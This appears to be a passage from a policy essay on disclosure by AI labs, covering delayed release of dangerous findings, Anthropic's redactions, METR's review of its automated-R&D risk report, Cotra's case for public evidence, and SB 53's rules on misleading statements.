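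The publication date for the cryptographic findings could depend on when vulnerable encryption is replaced. The labs expect to finish replacing their own by mid-2027, but publishing then would expose slower organisations. A sensible rule might set a first date and require that any extension be approved by someone outside the labs and the NSA, and published with its reasons. The labs could publish a hash of the findings now, so that nobody could change them undetected before release.

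A release date is useless for a discovery that will always be dangerous, such as an easy way to make a lethal virus. For other records, the delay has to be shorter when AI research moves faster. If research doubles in speed, a five-year delay covers ten years of progress at the old rate, and readers would learn about decisions long after they could change them.

### Disclosure helps rivals and attackers

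The main objection to disclosure is that it helps the wrong people. Anthropic's reason for its redactions is serious. If a race between labs is dangerous, helping the others catch up could make everyone less safe. Sharing details with a committee or regulator also creates risks, because each new copy can be lost. In January 1953, on an overnight train, the physicist John Wheeler lost part of a secret document about the hydrogen bomb that the Joint Committee's staff had compiled.

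The objection is much stronger against publishing methods than against publishing results. A rival that hears Anthropic's research has doubled in speed learns mainly that investing in AI researchers is worthwhile, not how to achieve the speedup, and Anthropic judged the figure safe enough to publish. The public, which might want to slow the company down or prepare for what is coming, needs the figure more than the method.

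The material in between, such as the analysis of bottlenecks, is harder to judge. It might help rivals, but it would also help people assess whether an intelligence explosion is near. Anthropic has both commercial and safety reasons to redact it, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. Someone outside Anthropic should at least check the decision. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses conclusions in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but it states that METR did not review whether leaving out the non-public evidence was appropriate.

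### Reports can be empty

Companies might also comply with every rule and tell people very little. In its original review of the February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this, and based its own conclusion partly on later evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic had based part of its case on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

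Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Auditors who certify claims about this risk now might mostly be certifying one another's judgement. Cotra concludes that more of the evidence needs to be public, because people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement.

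Even a vague report can be useful if someone can compare it with other evidence. METR could test Anthropic's definite claim, "not yet by a factor of 2", against the private version. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This may discourage lies more than vagueness, since a company can often avoid misleading statements by saying very little.

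Regulators could ask for specific numbers instead, such as how much computing power a company uses for AI research and how long its most capable model has been in internal use. These would be harder to obscure with careful wording, though companies could still choose definitions that make them look good.

Stricter disclosure can also make people record less. In 1993, members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public after a delay. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, 2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement. Safety researchers at an AI company might react the same way if they expected their internal messages to be published. It would be safer to require the company to disclose test results and decisions while letting its staff argue in private.
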